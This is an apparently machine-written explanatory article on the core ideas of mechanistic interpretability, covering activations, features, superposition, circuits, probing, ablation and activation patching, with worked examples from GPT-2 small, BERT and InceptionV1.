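# Activations, features, superposition and circuits: the core concepts of mechanistic interpretability

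## Activations, weights and the levels built on them

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by describing the computation inside it. A neural network is a long chain of multiplications, additions and a few simple nonlinear functions. Engineers choose the structure of the chain and a training objective, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the constants in the chain, often billions of them, until the outputs score well on that objective. The resulting network tends to work, but its makers usually cannot explain how. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

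Mechanistic interpretability studies the steps a model computes between its input and its output. Other kinds of interpretability research compare inputs with outputs, or measure which words of the input mattered most. Most mechanistic work now concerns transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude.

### Some vector arithmetic

A transformer processes text as vectors, which are lists of numbers. A vector can be pictured as an arrow, so (5, 5) goes five steps right and five steps up. The dot product of (5, 5) with an arrow of length one, such as (0.6, 0.8), gives how far (5, 5) reaches in that arrow's direction. It is the sum of the entry-by-entry products: 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. Multiplying (0.6, 0.8) by 7 gives (4.2, 5.6), the projection of (5, 5) onto that direction. Subtracting the projection from (5, 5) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is at a right angle to the projection.

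The remainder also happens to have length one, so (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) can serve as a new pair of axes. Mathematicians call a set of axes like this a basis. The same arrow is (5, 5) in the old basis and (7, 1) in the new one.

The choice of basis matters a lot, though, to anyone trying to read the numbers. In the old basis, the arrow (3, 4) has two nonzero entries. In the new basis, the same arrow is (5, 0), which means that one thing is present at strength 5 and the other is absent. Much of mechanistic interpretability is a search for axes that make activations this easy to read, in spaces with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

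### One prompt through GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, is convenient to analyze because it is tiny by present standards. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave it sentences that stop partway through a year, like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", then examined its predictions for the next two digits. Any number above 32 is a sensible ending here. Across 10,000 such prompts, the total probability the model assigned to later years was on average 81.7 percentage points higher than the total for the start year and earlier years.

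A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common years are single tokens, but the tokenizer splits rarer ones, so 1732 becomes "17" and "32". For each token, the model looks up a vector of 768 numbers, called the token's embedding, and adds another vector that marks the token's position. These sums are the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Every later part of the model takes its input from this stream and adds its output to it. Twelve layers then update the stream in turn, each consisting of an attention block followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron).

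Attention moves information between positions. Each attention block in GPT-2 small has twelve parallel heads, making 144 in the whole model. From the vector at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors called the query, the key and the value. To update the last position, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position so far, turns the results into shares that add up to one, and uses those shares to take a weighted average of the values. A final matrix maps the average back to 768 numbers, which the head adds to the stream at the last position. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a teaching tool for beginners, describes this as a look-up by similarity, in which the tokens whose keys best match the query supply the information. A head calculates where to draw information from separately from what to copy, and *A Mathematical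 Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases much of its analysis on this separation.

To find which heads matter for the war sentence, Hanna and colleagues gave the model's parts, one at a time, the input they would have had for a war that began in 1701, and measured how far the prediction shifted. They identified seven heads in layers 5 to 9, with layers numbered from 0 to 11. At the last position, these heads give a large share of their attention to the start year, "32", and what they add to the stream points towards the vector for "32". *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes the message to the later MLPs as "this is the reference number".

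An MLP works on the vector at one position at a time and has no access to the others, so the heads have to bring the start year over first. Each MLP in GPT-2 small contains 3,072 neurons, four times the width of the stream. A neuron takes the dot product of the stream vector with its input weights, adds a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to get its activation. The simplest such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The MLP multiplies each neuron's output weights by its activation, sums the 3,072 resulting vectors, and adds the total to the stream. Without the nonlinear function, the whole MLP would reduce to a single matrix and could compute much less.

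In the war sentence, the last four MLPs do most of the comparing. Those in layers 9 and 10 raise the scores of years after the start year. The MLP in layer 11 favours roughly the first fifty years after the start year, which seems to reflect a limit on how long a war can plausibly last. The MLP in layer 8 contributes mainly by changing the inputs to the other three.

Every part adds to the stream and none replaces it. If one leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the vector that comes out at the end is therefore a plain sum:

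final vector = embedding + (attention 0 + MLP 0) + … + (attention 11 + MLP 11)

To get a prediction, the model takes the dot product of the final vector at the last position with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each result is a score called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and scales them into probabilities that add up to one. A token whose logit is 2 points higher than another's gets about 7.4 times the probability. Because the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum, so a researcher can ask how many points the MLP in layer 10 directly contributed to the logit for "41". Elhage and colleagues use the same additivity to multiply the matrices of two distant layers into a "virtual weight", the strength of the direct connection between them.

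If you rotated the residual stream and adjusted every matrix that reads from or writes to it, the model's outputs would be exactly the same. So there is no reason to expect the 300th number in the stream to mean anything by itself. The inside of an MLP is different, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. ReLU turns (0.8, −0.6) into (0.8, 0), but in the rotated basis from before, the same arrow is (0, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Researchers say that the neurons form a privileged basis and the stream has none. Bereska and Gavves (2024) caution in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that meaningful directions in a privileged basis can line up with neurons, but need not.

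### Two complete lists

The numbers in this walk-through are of two kinds, activations and weights. Activations are the values the network computes between a given input and its output. If the war starts in 1745 instead, the activations change at every position from the second half of the year onward. The war prompt has twelve tokens, so the MLP neurons alone produce 12 × 12 × 3,072 = 442,368 activations before the model predicts a digit. Weights are constants fixed by training, and they stay the same for every prompt. The online calculator *GPT-2 Parameter Counter* gives a total of 124,439,808 weights for GPT-2 small, including the added constants. The MLPs hold 56.7 million and the attention blocks 28.3 million, and nearly all the rest are token embeddings.

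Anyone with a copy of the model can print both lists in full. Why is that not already an explanation?

Weights and activations are usually explained by analogy with software. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the weights to a compiled program and the activations to the computer's memory while the program runs. To understand a line such as y = x + 5, one has to know what x and y stand for. Likewise, to understand a weight of 0.3 between two neurons, one has to know what both neurons represent. The memory must also be divided into variables before it can be understood, and the reverse engineer has to work out where the divisions are. In a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah points out a further difficulty. Ordinary software is written as source code before it is compiled,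 whereas training produces the weights directly from an objective, so there was never a readable version to recover.

However many weights a model has, they form a finite description of its behaviour on every input, which is why Olah thinks they are worth decoding. A table listing what the model does for each input could not cover them all, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length.

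Someone reading GPT-2 small's activations one neuron at a time would miss how it computes "greater than". Hanna and colleagues found that most of the 3,072 neurons in the layer 10 MLP hardly mattered for the task, and that none of the others computed the comparison alone. No single neuron could, because its activation can only scale a fixed list of output weights up or down, while the correct pattern of outputs differs for each start year. Together, the ten most important neurons produce a rough version of the comparison, which gets sharper as more neurons are added.

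A pattern in the activations can also mislead researchers about what the model uses. Hanna and colleagues plotted the vectors entering the late MLPs and found the start years in order along a curve, which seemed well suited to comparing years. Yet removing the dimensions that showed this order barely changed the model's performance. A stronger intervention, erasing all the year information that a linear readout could extract from the heads' output, lowered the score from 81.7 to 64.7 per cent. The researchers describe the new score as only slightly lower, which understates the drop a little, but the model kept most of its ability.

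### The programme of *Zoom In*

If weights and activations make sense only together, the obvious plan is to find the variables first and then read the instructions that connect them. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, set out this plan in the form the field still uses. They had spent years on InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and they condensed what they had learned into three claims:

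1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer, and often a single neuron will do.
2. Weights connect features into circuits. A circuit is a subgraph of the network: some features and the weighted connections between them.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. The name for this is universality.

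Researchers still dispute what exactly counts as a feature, but curve detectors are an easy example to grasp. These are neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curved edges, each at its own orientation. Their input comes largely from cruder curve detectors in the previous layer. The positive weights between an early detector and a later one of similar orientation are arranged in the shape of the curve, while the weights between detectors of opposed orientations are negative. Once we know what both neurons detect, we can read the weights as an instruction to check, at each point along the curve, for a short piece of curve running the same way. This reading is also falsifiable, since someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

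Olah and colleagues called their claims speculative and compared them to three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims became part of biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

Universality was the least well supported of the three new claims, and Olah and colleagues admitted that their evidence for it was anecdotal. They had found a couple of simple features, such as curve detectors, in AlexNet, VGG19 and other image networks. The evidence as of 2026 is mixed. Barez and colleagues find support for a weak version, in which similar algorithms recur across models even where the internal encodings differ. The strong version, in which the encodings also converge, rests mostly on measures of similarity that recent studies found fragile. Olah and colleagues had said that a failure of universality would not be fatal to the research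 programme, though researchers would then have to study a handful of important models one by one instead of compiling something like a periodic table of features.

In *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) still sort the field's work under features, circuits and universality, but they note that "circuit" now also covers connections between whole heads and MLPs. The mechanism that Hanna and colleagues describe is a circuit in this looser sense.

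*Zoom In* also reported a problem with its own first claim. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues could find nothing that the three have in common. They called such neurons polysemantic. These neurons also make weights harder to interpret, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each combines 25 connections. Elsewhere in the network, the researchers found a clean car detector whose signal the next layer spread across neurons that mostly detect dogs. They guessed that the network saves neurons this way, since cars and dogs rarely need to be detected in the same place. This arrangement, which they named superposition, is why the list of levels has four entries instead of three.

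| Level | Question it answers | In the war sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Activations and weights | Which numbers does the network compute, and with which constants? | 442,368 neuron activations; 124 million weights |
| Features | What do the activations represent? | The start year is 32 |
| Superposition | How can a network store more features than it has dimensions? | Why "32" need not have a neuron of its own |
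| Circuits | How do features, or the parts that carry them, produce one another and the output? | Heads bring over the start year; MLPs raise later years |

Superposition is a hypothesis about how features share space, whereas the other entries are kinds of object. It sits below circuits because, in a diagram drawn between polysemantic neurons, every connection has all 25 possible readings. Each step from one row to the next needs an assumption about how networks represent things, which printing out more numbers can't replace. Barez and colleagues count the main assumptions, that features are directions and that networks superpose them, among the field's unproven hypotheses.

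## Observing a network and intervening on it

A pattern in a network's activations may play no part in what the network computes. The curve of start years in GPT-2 small hardly mattered to its predictions, and Hanna and colleagues could only find this out by changing the activations, running the rest of the model and comparing the outputs. Researchers call such a test an intervention. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes the shift from observing networks to intervening on them as central to recent interpretability work.

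### What a probe can show

The usual tool for observing a network is the linear probe. To train one, a researcher runs a trained model on many labelled examples, such as words labelled with their parts of speech, and saves the activation vector h at some layer for each word. The researcher then fits a matrix A and a vector b so that softmax(Ah + b) gives the correct labels as much probability as possible, and measures accuracy on examples held back from the fitting. The model does not change. Each row of A is a direction in activation space, so high accuracy means that the activations contain the label information in a form that one dot product per label, plus a constant, can recover.

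Even that conclusion can be wrong, because a flexible enough probe can learn the task on its own. To measure this effect, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to tag words with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary was given a random tag that it kept in every sentence. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can only get them right by memorising which word has which tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

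A linear probe got 97.2 per cent of the real tags right and 71.2 per cent of the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons got 97.3 per cent of the real tags right but also 92.8 per cent of the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Its high score on the real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 neurons raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points.

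Researchers still use control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports probes that predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's chain of reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only the position. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 main probes beat the controls.

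Even a selective probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this by deleting the information from BERT, a model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it, and checking what the model could no longer do. They trained a linear probe for some property, then removed the component of every activation vector that lay along the probe's directions. They trained a new probe on the resulting vectors and repeated the process until a probe did barely better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the cleaned vectors to the layer that predicts words.

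| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction before removal | After removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.12% | 94.00% | 94.21% | 93.75% |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.50% | 94.12% | 12.31% | 56.47% |

The two probes had similar accuracies, but removing one property had no effect on word prediction, while removing the other sharply reduced its accuracy. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with the effect of removal. Word-prediction accuracy started so high in this experiment because BERT could see the word it was predicting. With the word hidden, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy only from 57.71 to 56.89 per cent.

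The part-of-speech result overstated the effect, because the procedure removed 585 of BERT's 768 dimensions and a lot of other information with them. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with two methods that remove only 45 directions, one per tag. Accuracy fell to 65.39 per cent with one method and 70.96 with the other, while removing 45 random directions left it near 94. BERT does rely on part of speech, but removing that information lowers accuracy by 23 to 29 points rather than 82.

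This criticism applies less to the phrase-start result, since removing too much cannot explain why the model's performance didn't drop. But Barez and colleagues warn that a model may keep performing after information is removed because it has a second copy or another route to the same answer. Elazar and colleagues themselves suspected that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

### Ablation, patching and steering

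Deleting a direction is one form of ablation. In general, a researcher picks a part of the network (a neuron, a head, a whole MLP or a direction), overwrites its activation, lets the rest of the model run and measures the change in output. What to write in its place is a real choice:

- Zero ablation writes zeros. This is simple, but zero has no special meaning for most activations. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, considers it principled only for units whose default value is zero.
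- Mean ablation writes the part's average over a dataset. The average keeps whatever is constant across inputs and removes what varies.
- Resample ablation writes the value that the part took on a different input.

Activation patching also copies values between inputs, but the researcher chooses the two inputs to differ in one respect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

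1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations. The answer is "Paris".
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output. The answer is now "Rome".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one part's activation with the value saved from the clean run, and see how far the output moves towards "Paris".

Copying in this direction is called denoising. Copying corrupted values into the clean run is called noising, and amounts to resample ablation with a carefully chosen donor. Both methods find only the parts of the network that process the difference between the prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of pairing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can locate parts that distinguish Merkel from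 Biden, but it will miss any part that only registers that the answer should be a country, because that part does the same thing in both runs.

To put a number on the effect, researchers usually take the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of the corrupted answer, here "Paris" minus "Rome". Call this LD. The normalised patching effect is then:

effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

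Suppose LD is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 after patching. The effect is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75, so the patch restored three quarters of the difference. An effect of 0 means the patch didn't change LD, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value.

The score can mislead, though. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patch that simply damages the model tends to even out the logits. In the example, LD would go from −2 to 0, giving this useless patch a score of 2/6, or 0.33. They advise checking the individual logits as well. Scores can also fall below 0 or rise above 1, and they become unstable when the clean and corrupted runs barely differ. Asiaee cuts scores off at 0 and 1, which makes them easier to handle statistically but gives a harmful patch the same score as an irrelevant one.

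Asiaee also argues that an average score means little unless it is reported with a confidence interval and the range of inputs and interventions it covers. By the simplest bound in that work, estimating an average to within 0.05 at 95 per cent confidence takes 738 randomly drawn tests, provided the researcher fixes the number in advance. Running that many tests is practical for one part of a small model, but less so for every part of a large one.

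In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a chosen direction v to the activation h, giving h + αv, and observes how the model's behaviour changes. This test doesn't require a second prompt. The direction may come from a probe, or from subtracting the average activation on one kind of input from the average on another. α sets the strength of the change, and a negative α reverses its direction.

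### Necessary and sufficient

Noising and denoising can give opposite answers, even though they look symmetrical. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with a made-up network in which two parts, A and B, feed a third part, C, which produces the network's output. In one version C needs a clean signal from either A or B, and in the other it needs clean signals from both.

| Experiment | Either suffices (OR) | Both needed (AND) |
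|---|---|---|
| Clean run, corrupt A | B still carries the signal and the answer survives | C lacks A's signal and the answer is lost |
| Corrupted run, restore A | A alone repairs the answer | B is still corrupted and the answer stays wrong |

By symmetry, B gives the same results. A researcher who only removes parts one at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that neither A nor B matters in the OR network. One who only restores parts one at a time would wrongly conclude the same about the AND network.

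Interpretability papers often call a part "necessary" or "sufficient", and both words can be defined using the table. A is necessary if corrupting it in an otherwise clean run loses the answer. A is sufficient if restoring it in an otherwise corrupted run brings the answer back. Neither property implies the other, because the two tests start from different runs. A is sufficient but not necessary in the OR network, and necessary but not sufficient in the AND network. Patching A and B together breaks the clean run and repairs the corrupted run in both networks, so we can't tell how A and B combine by testing only the pair.

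A component can also be sufficient to restore an output without being the whole mechanism that produces it. For example, a model might complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an attention head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a later neuron that detects the combination and raises the score of "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's activation from the clean run repairs the output, because that value already reflects the head's work. This test alone would therefore miss the head. In the extreme case, restoring the whole final vector at the last position always repairs the prediction but doesn't show how the model arrived at it.

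Mueller compares the OR case to two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. Mueller advises ablating a part when it is active and also injecting its activation when it is not. Real models contain something like this, including backup heads that take over when a researcher disables the usual ones. But as of 2024, Mueller knew of no large language model in which researchers had shown fully redundant simultaneous causes. Contributions in these models mostly add up, so removing one tends to have a measurable effect.

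### Testing features and testing circuits

A claim about a feature usually says both that a direction represents something and that the model uses it. Probes test only the first part. If ablating the direction damages a behaviour, and ablating random directions does not, then later layers were relying on something along it. Patching gives more specific evidence. It can copy only the part of the activation that lies along the direction, from an input that has the property to one that lacks it. If the output changes to match, the direction carries that property in a form the model uses. Steering shows that adding to the activation along the direction can produce the behaviour, but the model may normally produce it by other means.

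A claim about a circuit covers the connections between parts as well as the parts themselves. Noising the parts one by one finds those the behaviour depends on, and denoising finds points where the relevant information passes through. Neither method shows whether part A affects the output directly or through part B. Researchers can test this with path patching, which sends A's new value to only one chosen part and its old value to all the others. To test a whole circuit, they can corrupt everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

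Such results can't always be chained together. A may influence B, and B may influence the output, even though changing A does not change the output. In an example that Mueller borrows from philosophy, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking. But the boulder did not cause the survival, since the hiker would have lived without it.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists four results needed to accept a circuit. Patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement circuit should preserve it, and the effect should carry over to new examples.

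### Activations the model never meets

All of this assumes that the altered network still works normally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) question that assumption in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Some published experiments multiply feature values by up to 15, and a network may behave strangely when given an activation that no input would produce.

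Milder interventions have the same problem. Suppose the values of two neurons always lie within a distance of 1 from (0, 0). Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are then possible, but combining the first number of one with the second number of the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 away and never occurs. Grant and colleagues found that several common methods produce such departures from normal values. They call a departure harmless if it doesn't affect later computation. They call it "pernicious" if it activates a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs, which in the worst case produces the answer the researcher hoped for.

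The usual reply is to choose realistic substitutes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy and colleagues, 2023) cites an argument for resampling, which is that zeros and averages take the model too far from activations it could really have. For example, if the joint activations of two neurons are spread evenly around a circle, their mean is the centre, where the activations never lie.

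Zhang and Nanda found some evidence that the choice matters in practice. They compared two ways of corrupting a prompt: swapping in a similar name and adding random noise to the embeddings. In GPT-2 XL, noise made the MLP layers that seemed to store facts stand out two to five times more sharply than swapping did. In GPT-2 small, noise largely wiped out the normal attention pattern of a head that detects repeated names. They recommend swapping names. Resampling can still produce an unrealistic combination of values, as in the (1, 1) example, because it only guarantees that each replaced value is realistic on its own.

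Another reply is to make only small changes to the activations. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) cites work by Vaidyanathan and colleagues showing that patching estimates include interactions between parts, and that these interactions grow with the distance between the old and new activations. A small change therefore gives a cleaner estimate of a part's own effect, but it may be little help in predicting what would happen if the part were missing altogether.

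Liu and Chen also tested whether researchers can detect the pernicious cases. In four language models, they planted extra pathways built to stay inactive on every benchmark prompt, and ran 1.4 million interventions. They could switch the pathways off, so they knew which successful interventions depended on them. Two standard measures of how far an altered activation lies from natural ones did not help identify these cases. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a task about pronouns, and never above 0.62 on any task.

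Looking downstream worked better. Liu and Chen kept each later neuron within the range it had in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. This test scored 0.82 or higher when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their usual ranges. It was unreliable when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual.

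In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 per cent for one type of intervention on a subject–verb agreement task. Liu and Chen deliberately made that intervention misleading by optimising it while excluding the directions that carry the genuine signal, so it is a poor guide to ordinary patching. But the figures for GPT-2 and Pythia could be too low, because the check used can miss unusual combinations.

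## What a feature is

Ablation and patching can show that a model relies on a direction, but whether that direction is a feature depends on the definition of "feature", which researchers disagree about. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four uses of the word: single neurons, directions, entries in a learned dictionary, and nodes of a circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that "feature" sometimes means a part of the model, such as a neuron, and sometimes what that part detects, such as a curve. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content.

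Neurons were the first vehicle that researchers tried, and most of the other definitions are responses to their failure.

### The case for the neuron

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) traces the early focus on neurons to the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, which holds that individual neurons are the structural and functional units of the nervous system. Neurons in artificial networks also form a privileged basis, which makes features more likely to align with individual neurons. If features did align this way, Bereska and Gavves write, understanding a network would be no harder than describing all its neurons and their connections.

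The curve detectors of InceptionV1 are the best evidence for this view. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten of these neurons in one layer and claimed that the neurons respond to curves themselves, not to something that tends to accompany curves. They also claimed that the neurons respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures, have no meaningful second function, and together cover every orientation.

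One experiment adjusted the pixels of an image to make a neuron fire as strongly as possible. The result was always a curve, even when the researchers also optimized for variety among the images. This is good causal evidence, because everything in the final image is there to raise the activation. But it only shows what activates the neuron most, and it could have a second function that appears at weaker activations.

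To check this, Nick Cammarata sorted over 800 photographs by hand, without seeing how strongly one of the neurons had responded to them. The strongest responses came from clear curves in the right orientation. The neuron fires in only 11 per cent of cases, usually weakly, and Cammarata could see no curve in many of the images that weakly activated it. When the researchers weighted the cases by activation, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent of the total. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. Tracing which earlier neurons had caused the response gave this explanation some support, because it revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed, but 55 per cent is still not very high for such a carefully studied neuron.

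Artificial drawings gave cleaner results. Some drawn curves raised activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Angles produced weaker responses, which grew as the researchers rounded off the corner. When they rotated a photograph of a curve, one neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation took over. However, barely visible changes to a drawn curve could change the activation by several standard deviations.

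The remaining evidence comes from the weights. Later neurons that detect circles and spirals take input from the curve detectors, as one would expect. For *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues also built a small network by hand, setting its weights according to the algorithm they had read from InceptionV1. Its artificial curve neurons responded much like the originals across a range of sizes and orientations. A badly mistaken account of the algorithm would be unlikely to produce this result.

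Even here, the neurons were an incomplete list of features. The ten curve detectors left large gaps in the range of orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) looked for the missing ones with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary. These entries, called latents, included curve detectors that filled several of the gaps and corresponded to no single neuron. The SAE also split a "double curve" neuron, which responds to two very different orientations, into two ordinary curve detectors and a leftover one that still responded to both. The leftover shrank when Gorton trained SAEs with a stronger penalty on latent activity, which suggests that the method partly caused it.

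### Neurons with several meanings

Most neurons are harder to interpret than curve detectors. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that clean neurons seem to be rare in large language models. The standard example of a neuron that is hard to interpret is the cat-and-car neuron, which is also in InceptionV1. When Olah and colleagues optimised images to excite it, they got whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a shared pattern.

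A neuron can respond to different-looking inputs and still represent one concept. For example, InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads separately, then combines the two in neurons that detect dog heads facing either way. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if two distinct concepts each activate it strongly and changing those activations affects the model's behaviour for both.

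Some measurements of polysemanticity fall well short of this standard. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) took the 30 per cent of GPT-2's neurons that were most active for each of the two classes in IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, and found that the two groups overlapped by more than 60 per cent. Two random groups of that size would overlap by about 30 per cent. But a neuron that responds to film reviews in general would be in both groups despite having only one meaning. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that the inputs behind an apparently mixed response may also share a word. A neuron that detects the word "bank" could look as though it mixes finance with rivers.

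Even so, many neurons are truly polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share dimensions. People sometimes use the two terms interchangeably, but superposition is a hypothesis about what causes the polysemanticity observed in neurons, and there are other possible causes.

The simplest reason one number in an activation vector can respond to several features is that the features don't line up with the axes. Suppose a model represents cats along (0.6, 0.8) and cars along (0.8, −0.6). These directions are at right angles, and there are as many dimensions as features, so nothing is in superposition. Yet the first number is 0.6 for a cat and 0.8 for a car, so it responds to both. There is no reason to expect training to prevent this in the residual stream, and it can happen in an MLP too.

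Noise during training may also cause neurons to have several meanings. Some training methods randomly switch off neurons, which makes it risky to store a feature in only one of them. Bereska and Gavves cite work by Marshall and Kirchner suggesting that networks then spread each feature over several neurons, so each neuron ends up with several meanings.

Polysemanticity can also arise by chance from a network's initial weights. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with enough neurons for every feature to have its own. In these networks, the random initial weights can favour the same neuron for several features, and noise or a training penalty that encourages sparsity can then keep those features on that neuron.

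A list of polysemantic neurons therefore can't establish superposition. Researchers also need to show that they can recover more features from the activations than there are dimensions. The car detector that InceptionV1 spreads over its dog neurons is suggestive, because the network had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them, but the mixing could still be accidental. Superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons, as in the residual stream, which has no neurons in the strict sense.

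### Five definitions and three hard cases

If neurons aren't features, what are? Three cases show how far the proposed definitions differ:

- BERT's final activations contain information about where phrases start, but removing it hardly affects word prediction, as Elazar and colleagues found.
- AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on a chemical structure that no human has ever described. Elhage and colleagues use this hypothetical example.
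- A researcher picks a direction in activation space at random.

| A feature is… | Phrase starts | Undescribed chemical structure | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| a property of the input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| a concept people recognise | Yes | No | Rarely |
| a direction in activation space | Yes | Yes, if it has a direction | Yes |
| something a large enough network would give its own neuron | Unclear | Probably | Almost certainly not |
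| a unit of the model's computation | Not at this point in BERT | Yes | No |

**A property of the input.** The glossary of *Zoom In* defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, meaning any rule that turns an input into one number. Even a random direction qualifies, because each input's activation vector has a dot product with it. Elhage and colleagues object that "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" would be features as much as "cat" and "car", although they look like mixtures. The number of vowels in a prompt would also qualify, whether or not the model represents it. Olah and colleagues avoid some of these problems by reserving the term "meaningful feature" for a feature that responds to a property we can articulate.

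A feature can be defined as **a concept people recognise**. This excludes most random directions, but it makes what counts as a feature depend on what we know. InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, apparently to detect the edges of objects against blurred backgrounds. These high-low frequency detectors confused Olah and colleagues at first. Under this definition, they became features when someone worked out what they did, though the network hadn't changed. Bereska and Gavves also mention that imperceptible changes to an image can fool a network, which some researchers interpret as evidence of features that only the model can use.

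A feature can be defined as a **direction in activation space**. Directions are easy to work with, because a dot product measures how strongly an activation points along one, and adding a vector along that direction changes the amount. But even a two-dimensional space has infinitely many directions, and most of them presumably mean nothing in particular. The definition also excludes anything that takes several dimensions or a curved surface to represent. It is better understood as a hypothesis about the form features take than as a test of which directions are features.

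A feature can be defined as something a large enough network would give its own neuron. Elhage and colleagues had this definition in mind when they wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*. It allows for features without human names, and it should exclude "cat plus car", because a network with room to spare would presumably detect cats and cars separately. They admit that the definition is slightly circular and say they aren't very attached to it. It is also hard to apply, since nobody can inspect the hypothetical larger network to see whether it has a neuron for, say, phrase starts. Work by Lecomte and colleagues raises a further problem. If features can share neurons by accident even when there is plenty of room, extra size doesn't guarantee each feature its own neuron.

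**A unit of the model's computation.** Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour related to it. Neither condition is enough alone. Adding a large enough multiple of a random direction to the activations will change a model's output, whether or not the direction represents anything. BERT's final activations contain a structure that predicts where phrases start but has no causal effect on related behaviour. Phrase starts could still be a feature in an earlier layer, so under this definition, whether something is a feature depends on where in the model it is.

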